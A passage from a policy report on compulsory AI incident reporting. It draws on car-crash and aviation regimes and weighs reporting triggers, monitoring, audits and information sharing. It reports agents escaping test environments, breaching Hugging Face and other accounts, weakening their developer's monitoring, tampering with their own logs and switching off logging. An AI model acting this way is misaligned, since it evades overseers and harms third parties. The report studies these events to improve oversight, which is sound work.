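No one knows whether the reports have prevented a blowout. Losses of well control are so rare that a few more or fewer in a year would be weak evidence, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of the reports. The secrecy also makes enforcement harder. The statisticians can compare the reports with other records of drilling activity, but they are not allowed to tell the regulator which company left something out.

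### Automated driving: three fields a company may hide

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems*, such as those in robotaxis, drive without a human supervising. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The order applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 a third amendment gave them five days and stopped requiring reports of some less severe driver assistance crashes.

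NHTSA publishes the reports, which reverses its default for early warning counts. According to Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the agency, a company may claim confidentiality for three fields:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions for which the company had designed the system, known as its *operational design domain*;
- the written account of the crash.

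The third field matters most because it contains the account of how the crash happened. The other entries can show only that, for example, a car hit a cyclist at a certain place and time. Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to hide what happened in a crash on a public road.

#### Tesla's redactions

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash account it filed, according to the news site Electrek. It then released all 17. Electrek judged that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found some of them concerning. The redactions had therefore hidden facts that favoured Tesla in most cases, and had also kept outsiders from identifying the concerning crashes.

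Tesla still redacts almost everything in its reports on driver assistance, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek's reporters have been using some basic facts that remain visible to match these reports one by one with local news coverage of fatal crashes. This method only works for crashes that made the news.

The Washington Post sued under FOIA for some of Tesla's records. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled mostly for Tesla and NHTSA, according to the legal news service Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that releasing the crash accounts and system versions would cause competitive harm. But NHTSA had not shown the same for the data on operational design domains, so it still had to show harm even after *Argus Leader*.

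The dispute also covers the information NHTSA gathers when it follows up on crash reports. In March 2026 the agency asked Tesla for data on eight reported crashes. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla sought to withhold from the public the parts of its answer it had marked as confidential.

#### Late and missing reports

Letting companies keep three fields secret did not ensure prompt or complete reports. NHTSA opened an audit with *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A month later, NHTSA began formally questioning Tesla with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

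In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the most important fact. The company later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The dragging belonged in the account of the crash, which companies may hide from the people best placed to notice an omission, including witnesses.

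Some companies learn of crashes too late to report them on time. The duty begins only when a company receives notice of a crash, and a company that collects little data from its cars receives fewer notices. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called a month after it happened. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

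This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will file more reports than one that waits for a customer to complain, even if its cars crash less often. Comparisons based on early warning reports are unreliable for the same reason.

NHTSA has proposed extending the reporting requirement for three more years. Consumer Reports supports this but wants the agency to make companies report any crash their technology can detect.

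### Where secrecy helped and where it delayed warnings

In Denmark, often only the person who made a mistake knew about it. A pilot who took a wrong turn on a taxiway could expect nobody to find out, so the threat of publicity was enough to keep many people silent. Under the company regimes, by contrast, relatives, hospitals, police officers and lawyers may also know about a death or injury, so a company that conceals one risks being caught.

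None of the four US regimes offers a before-and-after test like Denmark's. The nearest equivalent would be to compare what device makers reported before and after the FDA opened its files in 2019, but nobody seems to have done this. So for now, the claim that companies will report less if the public can read their reports is based mainly on companies' own predictions.

The Danish result is most relevant to the employees of an AI developer. An engineer who sees an agent escape a test may have configured that test, and may tell a supervisor only if it is safe to admit it. Warnings can also stall inside a company, as the warning about the agents' message board did at OpenAI. The European rules require staff to report to their employer and protect them when they do. The three state AI laws require a report only from the company.

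Warnings came late when the law hid reports from people who could have acted on them. Parents could have stopped using the Rock 'n Play, and surgeons could have checked their staplers more carefully. In aviation, regulators and investigators receive the reports and can act on them without telling the public, and an airline learns of its own staff's mistakes before the authorities do. Passengers would have little use for a report about a confusing taxiway. Offshore drilling falls in between, because the maker of a faulty valve learns of the failure but other oil companies using the same valve may see only a total.

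### What the numbers cannot show

The number of incident reports can rise because of greater danger, greater willingness to report, or more traffic. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes the growth in its reports since 2019 to a better reporting culture, more commercial flights, and conflicts that disrupt GPS signals over large areas.

A short series of incident reports can mislead. In autumn 2002, Denmark's aviation authority campaigned to prevent runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign probably prompted more pilots to recognise and report incursions at first, so the early rise is not good evidence that runways became more dangerous. The later fall could reflect safer flying, as Christensen believes, or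 fading interest in reporting.

A count is easier to interpret if researchers know what share of events it captures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's database. Bird strikes often leave damage or remains that several people can see, and the share may be far lower for less visible events. Paul Wilson, an official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, told FlightGlobal that more than ten air traffic incidents probably went unreported for each one that a controller reported, though this was his belief rather than a measurement.

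The worst cases also receive the most attention. The Rock 'n Play is famous because it went wrong, and the committee that investigated it recommended repealing section 6(b). The section's defenders value it for stopping the commission from wrongly accusing safe products, but nobody has counted how often it has done so. The evidence from aviation has the opposite bias, because the Danish authority and the European Commission were assessing systems that they ran or had proposed.

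For frontier AI, evidence from aviation may be more useful than evidence from cars. Marc Baumgartner, then president of the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, told FlightGlobal that serious car accidents are common enough to provide data without any special reporting. Aviation accidents are so rare that investigators have to learn from incidents that harmed nobody, and most of those remain unknown unless someone involved reports them.

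## What should have to be reported, how soon, and how would omissions be found?

Under the three state laws, regulators will receive almost no reports of harmless incidents, which aviation regulators learn from. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed requiring reports of more kinds of incidents, but they disagree about which harmless ones developers should have to report. Broader requirements would also achieve little if developers could ignore them without anyone noticing.

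### Four invented events

The proposals differ in how they would treat these four events, all invented, at one frontier developer:

- Intruders copy the weights of the company's newest model. So far nobody has used the copy to cause harm.
- An agent gets out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. It reads some public web pages before staff shut it down an hour later.
- A user of the company's chatbot asks for help making a virus more contagious. Automated filters block every request, and the company closes the account.
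- A model still in training proves far better at finding flaws in software than the company's researchers had predicted. It has used this ability only in tests.

California's current law would not require a report of any of them.

### Four proposals for the trigger

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. This could include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also cover incidents involving unreleased models, because developers are usually the first to use their own best models and may run them with fewer safeguards. By this standard, the company would report the theft, the escape and the jump in hacking ability. It would report the blocked requests only if they involved something new, such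 as an unfamiliar way of trying to evade the filters.

This test has the same weakness as the deception category in the state laws. A developer would have to judge what would surprise a government, which is no easier than judging whether an event raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency turn the principle into specific rules. The agency could later stop requiring reports of the kinds of events that officials had come to understand.

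The Frontier Model Forum would tie mandatory reports to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Reporting the escape, the blocked requests and the jump in ability would probably be voluntary. The theft is harder to classify because it has harmed nobody but is a completed crime rather than a near miss, and the forum's brief sets no threshold that would settle the question. Under the forum's existing sharing agreement, the company's rivals could learn of all four events without the government learning of any.

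Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, favour a compulsory system with a wide scope. Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal counts near misses as incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. That definition would probably cover the theft and the escape. Read literally, it would also cover the blocked requests, because the user might have caused serious harm if the filters had failed. But it could leave out the jump in ability, which Wei and Heim would class as a hazard because nothing has yet come close to going wrong.

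OpenAI's proposal is the narrowest. On 21 August 2026 the company, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal concerned incidents in which a model's conduct could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That description fits the breach of Hugging Face almost exactly, but it would leave out theft by human intruders, abilities that a model has shown only in tests, and agents that weaken their own developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's did in cases it disclosed in October.

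None of these proposals addresses the four events directly, so the table applies their general wording.

| Trigger | Weights stolen | Agent escapes | Misuse blocked | Ability jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No | No | No | No |
| Anything likely to change the understanding of risk | Yes | Yes | Only if the method is new | Yes |
| Defined harms, with near misses left to voluntary sharing | Unclear | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
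| Incidents and near misses | Probably | Yes | Yes, read literally | Probably not |
| Models' conduct that could compromise third parties | No | Only if it endangered someone else's systems | No | No |

California's officials have concentrated on escapes. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (18 September 2026), Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. Such wording would probably cover the invented escape, but not the theft or the jump in ability. Legislators may go further. At a hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation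 when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Triggers an employee can recognise

A carmaker's clerk can recognise a customer complaint without estimating any risk. An AI law could come close to that by describing events instead of asking what they imply:

- Someone without permission has copied a model's weights.
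- An agent has reached a network or system that its developer had not let it use.
- A model has crossed a capability threshold that the developer set in its published safety framework.

The theft and the escape are the easiest to define because security teams already investigate break-ins. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, advises governments to begin with AI security incidents.

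A model's abilities are harder to define in a rule. A developer that chooses its own thresholds can set them high to avoid reporting. An agency could set them instead, though it would need to understand the tests. Reporting based on abilities might also appeal to some people who want a narrow law. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, policy analyst Thierer said he preferred to focus on critical incidents involving "very specific capabilities".

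Blocked attempts at misuse do not need individual reports, because the filters worked and a popular chatbot may refuse dangerous requests many times a day. A regulator would learn more from the total number of blocked attempts, and from a separate report whenever someone gets past the filters.

### What a low bar and a high bar cost

If the reporting threshold is too low, the office receives more reports than it can read, as NHTSA did with drivers' complaints. Developers already face a similar problem, because automated monitoring produces large numbers of alerts that people must sort, as Sidhu and colleagues note. A law that required developers to send those alerts to a government would shift the sorting to people who know less about the systems.

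Penalties can add to the number of uninformative reports. If a company can be fined for failing to report an incident but not for filing a useless report, its lawyers will tend to report everything in the vaguest defensible terms. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will interpret a vague definition of an incident differently, so their reports will not be comparable.

The forum also fears that a broad reporting duty would discourage companies from warning each other. That fear is justified if telling the forum about an incident triggers the duty. The risk mostly disappears if companies must report any incident they know about, because a developer that has to report a theft anyway loses little by warning its rivals.

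If the reporting threshold is too high, the office will receive no serious reports until there is a disaster, so its staff will have had no practice handling them. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law limited to deaths and enormous losses gives governments only information they would have anyway.

How high the reporting threshold should be depends on how much a report demands. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many kinds of events if each report is short, and should require longer disclosures only for narrow categories. Current state laws combine a very high threshold with a very short form, so developers report almost nothing, and any reports they did file would contain little information.

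If a legislature leaves the definition of a reportable incident entirely to an agency, the definition may take years. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report under it, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. A statute could avoid that wait by listing a few triggers that apply immediately and letting the agency add or remove others.

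### The reward for not looking

A company cannot report an event that it never noticed. In the invented case, a developer will discover the jump in hacking ability only if it tests for it, and the escape only if it monitors its agents. A duty to report what the company knows therefore gives it a reason to test and monitor less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by skipping them or doing them badly.

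The most useful part of OpenAI's August request asks for a law requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A developer that failed to monitor would then break the law, even if nobody ever learned what it had missed.

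Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering and computing, and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought more advanced models might need them.

The legislature could limit the duty to large developers, which the state laws define by revenue. That would answer Kimura, but it would leave out a young company that had raised enough money to train a frontier model and had little revenue. Such a company may have the weakest monitoring of all. A duty that grew with the computing power used in training would match the danger better, since a company that can pay for a very large training run can probably afford to monitor it.

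Automated monitoring will still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems.

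Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer does not suffer for finding problems that its rivals never looked for. This would work better for minor events than for serious ones such as stolen model weights, where the office needs to know which company was affected.

### How soon

The Frontier Model Forum and Arnold and Llerena disagree about what should trigger a report but largely agree about timing. The forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form assumes the company has already found the root cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of stopping the incident, and give the details once the incident is over or when officials ask. The EU's Code already works in stages, with a first report within days and a final one after the developer has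 resolved the incident.

The first notice needs only facts that others could act on: what happened and when, which model was involved, whether the incident is still going on, and who else might be at risk. A company could write it in an hour. New York's 72-hour deadline seems workable for a notice this short, but an agent still operating outside the company's control on the internet would call for a shorter one.

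Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the breach of Hugging Face, could allow a more relaxed timetable. That makes sense for the full report but less for the notice, because OpenAI's agents also entered four accounts on other services during that attack, and the owners of those accounts had an interest in hearing about it quickly.

The full report should explain why the event happened. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the July breach would serve as a form for almost any escape:

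- How hard was the test environment to escape, and had the company secured it properly?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did the models differ from the ones the public uses?
- How did the company detect the problem, and how long did that take?
- Had it seen similar behaviour before?
- How quickly did it warn the people affected?
- When will it resume testing, and with what new safeguards?

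The question about similar behaviour matters most for a regulator trying to learn. An honest answer from OpenAI would have led the regulator back to the agents' message board in May.

Companies should report small events as periodic totals. The company in the invented case could report each quarter how many dangerous requests its filters had blocked, sorted by subject. One blocked request about a virus means little, but a threefold rise in such requests over a year would interest a health agency. Totals need a counting rule. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a company could report it as one incident or about 700. A sensible rule would count the attack as one incident and give the number of agents separately.

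Regular reports would also suit the jump in ability, unless it crossed a threshold. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other evaluators argue that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch. Large developers must already send the three states regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and could include an unexpected test result in the next one.

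### Finding what companies leave out

SB 53 contains no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify that they comply.

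To find an omission, someone has to compare what a company reported with another record of the same event. That record can come from the company's own files, an auditor, a victim or an employee.

#### The company's own files

An agency with inspection powers can check security tickets, agent logs and internal messages for events that weren't reported to the government. Arnold and Llerena consider investigative powers necessary because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. These powers do little if the agency doesn't use them, as NHTSA's reliance on an "honor system" showed.

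Inspectors can also only examine what developers have kept, so a law would have to say which records they must keep and for how long. In July, OpenAI accidentally erased agents' messages while rebuilding an internal service. Sidhu and colleagues propose preserving agents' actions, changes in their permissions, and records of who approved what. They warn that the memory systems agents now use may not support an investigation, and that logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records, so developers should store logs where agents cannot change them.

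The rules could also require each company to sign a statement every quarter that it had searched its records and reported every incident it found. This would add little work. A company that failed to report an incident could then no longer claim to have overlooked the requirement, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a missing report.

#### Auditors

Illinois's audits will not check whether a developer reported every incident, and Khan finds a similar gap in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under that framework, auditors would test whether a company followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She recommends that developers confidentially file unredacted versions of these reports with a regulator, who could then check for gaps.

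In September, Newsom signed two California laws on outside checks of AI, according to the Governor of California. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An order from the governor gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The order also raised the question of whether large developers should have to host these organisations inside their laboratories for periodic audits. An auditor on the premises could pick fifty security tickets at random and ask why the company had or had not reported each one.

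The limits OpenAI set on the investigation of its agents showed that much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

#### Victims and other outsiders

A victim's report, like Hugging Face's in July, is strong evidence because the company that caused the harm cannot edit it. California's portal accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But nothing requires officials to compare the public's reports with the developers' reports.

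Outsiders can help find omissions only when an event reaches them. A website operator might notice the invented agent, but nobody outside the company would know about the jump in ability, and probably nobody would know about the theft until the thieves used the weights.

#### Employees

For events like those, the best source is often an employee. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects and weakened other safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who happened to see agents exchanging messages might not be protected, because managing such risks was not part of the job. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, found whistleblower protections in most of the systems it examined but not in New York's RAISE Act.

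The narrow reporting trigger further weakens whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects employees who reveal a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the law did not require a company to report an escape, its silence would not be a violation, and an employee who revealed the escape would have to show the catastrophic danger instead. A broader trigger would therefore protect more of the people who could expose an omission, even if the legislature did not change the whistleblower section.

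#### Penalties

A company that thinks only about money will hide an incident when reporting it would cost more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, which is probably less than a large developer would lose from a damaging report. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which has an expected cost of $60 million at the same odds. Companies also fear lawsuits, resignations and angry customers if a concealed incident comes out.

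By the same calculation, raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two would deter as much as multiplying the fine by five. The law should also fine companies much less for reporting an incident late than for concealing it. Otherwise a company that finds an old incident in its logs, as OpenAI may have done after July, would have a reason not to report it.

### The offices that would read the reports

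The Frontier Model Forum warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them. For example, an official judging the invented escape would have to know whether the test environment was hard to break out of. It is unclear how many people each of the four governments has assigned to this work.

In California, the reports go to an emergency management office, which lists its reporting portal under its cybersecurity centre. Staff there probably understand break-ins and stolen weights better than deceptive models or unexpected test results. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on how to carry out SB 53. The Government Operations Agency will set the criteria for outside verifiers, so the people who read incident reports and those who oversee the verifiers will work in different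 agencies.

New York's new office is part of a financial regulator, which has experience supervising large companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems. But the office will have to find people who understand frontier models.

No federal office yet receives compulsory reports of AI incidents. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models with developers' cooperation. Khan writes that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no state can match, but lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' own experts. She also finds that agencies do not yet have workable ways to share what they know. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI evaluate models before release, but Khan argues that this requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up.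 The same would be true of any duty to investigate incidents.

The AI Office in Brussels will receive the most detailed reports, because the Code of Practice requires them to give the chain of events and the root cause. It therefore needs the most technical skill to recognize explanations that are convincing but wrong.

All four offices have to recruit from a small group of people whom the companies also want to hire. Since work on *Trust but Verify* ended, Chen has joined California's emergency office, one of his co-writers has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

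## Who should see a report, and what may it be used for?

People outside the office that receives a report can often do more about the problem than the office can. A rival developer may have the same flaw, and a hospital whose network an agent entered may need to change its passwords that night. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company has already done most of the work once it has written a report, so a government wastes that work if it leaves the report with a single state agency. But each additional reader adds a risk to the company or the public.

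### Governments

The receiving agency needs the whole report, because it has to judge whether the company's explanation makes sense and ask about anything missing. The main danger is that the reports could be stolen. An agency with reports from every frontier developer would hold descriptions of working attacks on all the leading models, which would make it a better target for spies than any one company.

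The closest US precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers cyberattacks on companies in sectors such as energy and finance. It requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which receives the reports, to store them under at least the security standard for federal systems whose breach would do serious harm. Reports that describe attacks that still work on frontier models would probably justify the stricter standard for systems whose breach would be catastrophic.

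Other agencies have powers and knowledge that the agency first receiving a report lacks. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, counterintelligence officers would have more use for the report than an emergency management office. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security, and they find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

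Under CIRCIA, CISA must pass reports to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must send it to CISA within the same time. If that agency owed the company stricter confidentiality, CISA must honour it. An AI law would need a similar rule, because California's exemption of incident reports from its public records law does not bind an agency in another state.

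Allied governments may learn things that the United States does not collect. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they want the United States to negotiate one. However, a foreign government could pass shared information to its own AI companies, and a developer would struggle to stop it from abroad. Sharing the attack method and causes but not how the company trained the model would remove most of the temptation.

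### The people and companies affected

A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to be notified first, but it needs the least detail. If it knows which systems the agent reached, when, and with which passwords, it can lock the agent out, search its logs and warn its customers. The Australian government had no chance to do any of this for about three months after an agent entered its Medicare portal.

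The notice need not explain why the model misbehaved, so it reveals little about the developer's methods. The developer's main worry is that the victim who receives the notice is also the person most likely to sue, but that doesn't justify hiding the harm from them until the evidence is gone.

### Rival developers, and why their reports are worth pooling

Other developers can use a report to look for the same weakness in their own models, and together they can learn things that none of them could learn alone. CISA similarly hopes that better data on cyberattacks will help connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

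Suppose five developers run agents in similar test environments. From experience, each expects an average of one case a quarter in which an agent switches off its own logging. This quarter, each sees two.

The *Poisson distribution* is a standard way to judge whether two cases is unusual. It gives the chance of each possible number of events in a period, assuming they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k events is λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!. With λ at 1, the chances of no cases and of exactly one case are each about 37 percent, which leaves about 26 percent for two or more. A developer would see a quarter with two or more cases about once a year by luck, so its engineers could reasonably ignore it.

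If the five counts are independent, their total also follows a Poisson distribution, with an expected value of 5. The developers have seen 10 between them, and a total of 10 or more happens by chance about 3 percent of the time, or roughly once in eight years. Someone who could see all five counts would have good reason to ask what had changed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the last two rows show:

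| Who is counting | Cases expected | Cases seen | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| All five together | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| All five, if the true average is 1.5 each | 7.5 | 10 | 22% |
| All five, if their counts always rise and fall together | 5 | 10 | 26% |

The third row shows how much the result depends on the baseline. A developer that has only recently begun to monitor its agents may not know whether one case or one and a half is normal, and that difference is enough to make an alarming quarterly total ordinary. The fourth row shows the extreme case of dependence, in which the five counts are always equal. The total then reaches ten whenever any one developer sees two, so pooling makes the result no more surprising. Real counts would fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, since a new trick posted online might affect several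 models at once.

Pooling also needs common definitions. If one company reports a logging failure and another reports the same kind of event as a monitoring fault, nobody will count them together, as happened with the GM ignition switch. On its revised form of November 2026, CISA asks companies to describe attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, an established catalogue of attackers' methods. AI developers have no equally settled vocabulary for what their agents do wrong. Even with shared terms, an office that tracked 30 kinds of failure would get about one alarm like this every quarter by chance. The office should respond to such an alarm by asking for details, and wait for the answers before issuing a public warning.

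Each of the five developers can send its count to the office, which tells all of them the total, so none has to see a rival's figures. This works better with five companies than with two, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total to get the other's.

### What developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement is the only arrangement of this kind known to be in use. It grew out of informal briefings. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the forum had earlier arranged briefings for researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and on OpenAI's misuse reports.

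The agreement limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. All nine must serve safety or security. A company could use a rival's report of a jailbreak to strengthen its own filters, but it should not use a rival's warning about a new capability to decide what to build next. The forum has not said how it would detect a breach, and safety work and product planning could be hard to tell apart inside a company.

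In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The forum says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements, but it has given no figures and has not described any improvement in enough detail for an outsider to judge it.

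The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that it was sharing information through the forum about *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one without permission. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. There is a safety argument for sharing this information, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies also have a strong commercial motive to cooperate, since the article cites estimates by US officials that such copying costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year.

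It is much less clear that companies volunteer information that embarrasses them. An escaped agent is more embarrassing than a jailbreak because it reflects the developer's own carelessness rather than an outsider's ingenuity. In the five-developer example, the company with the most failures would have the most reason to withhold its figures. The agreement also does not cover xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer, although the forum plans a trial with frontier companies outside its membership.

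### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can help them reach such agreements. An incident report might include sensitive information, like a company's plan to postpone a release or a shortage of computing power, but a description of the failure itself rarely does.

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down development together, which is much broader than permission to share incident reports (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators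 tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Lawyers disagree about whether even narrower cooperation needs a new law. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave developers more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. These positions are compatible, because a company may be legally free to share and still hesitate when its lawyers can't promise that a court will agree.

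Cybersecurity law offers a precedent for protecting companies that share information, but some of its protections are temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of an attack for defensive purposes, and it bars state governments from using what companies share with them to regulate lawful activity. A stopgap measure keeps the Act's liability protections in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long renewal has stalled in the Senate, where committee chairman Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies will be slow to build a permanent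 channel if the protections it relies on may lapse.

Compulsory reporting avoids most of this problem. If each developer must report to a government office, and the office decides what to pass on, the developers make no agreement with one another. An industry body would not have that advantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up their own standards authority, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices US stockbrokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body could pool incident reports and bring more technical skill to them than a state agency has. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and an AI authority without one would let the companies decide who could see reports of their own failures.

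### Investigators, courts and the public

Independent investigators can check a company's account against its records, and the public can learn from their findings without reading the records. But investigators might take secrets with them when they change jobs, and people in this field often move between governments, testing organisations and developers.

A lawsuit over chemicals shows how to manage that risk. Environmental groups sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for withholding too much of what companies submit about new chemicals. In December 2025 a federal court ordered the EPA to release several hundred unredacted submissions and thousands of attachments under a protective order, according to Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026). The groups' lawyers must file secret material under seal, discuss it only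 in closed hearings, and return or destroy it when the case ends.

An AI office could admit vetted investigators on similar terms, and it would decide what they examined. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI made that decision itself.

Courts can use a report to compensate people hurt by an incident. If they do, companies may have lawyers remove anything that sounds like an admission from their reports. Publishing reports would tell the public the basic facts and outside experts the causes, but it could also help attackers and make the companies that search hardest for incidents look worst.

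The office can share different parts of a report with different audiences because the parts carry different risks. The table shows one way to divide an invented report about an agent that escaped a test and entered a hospital's booking system.

| Part of the report | Who needs it first | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Company, date and kind of harm | The agency | Within days |
| Systems entered and passwords taken | The agency and the hospital | Never in detail |
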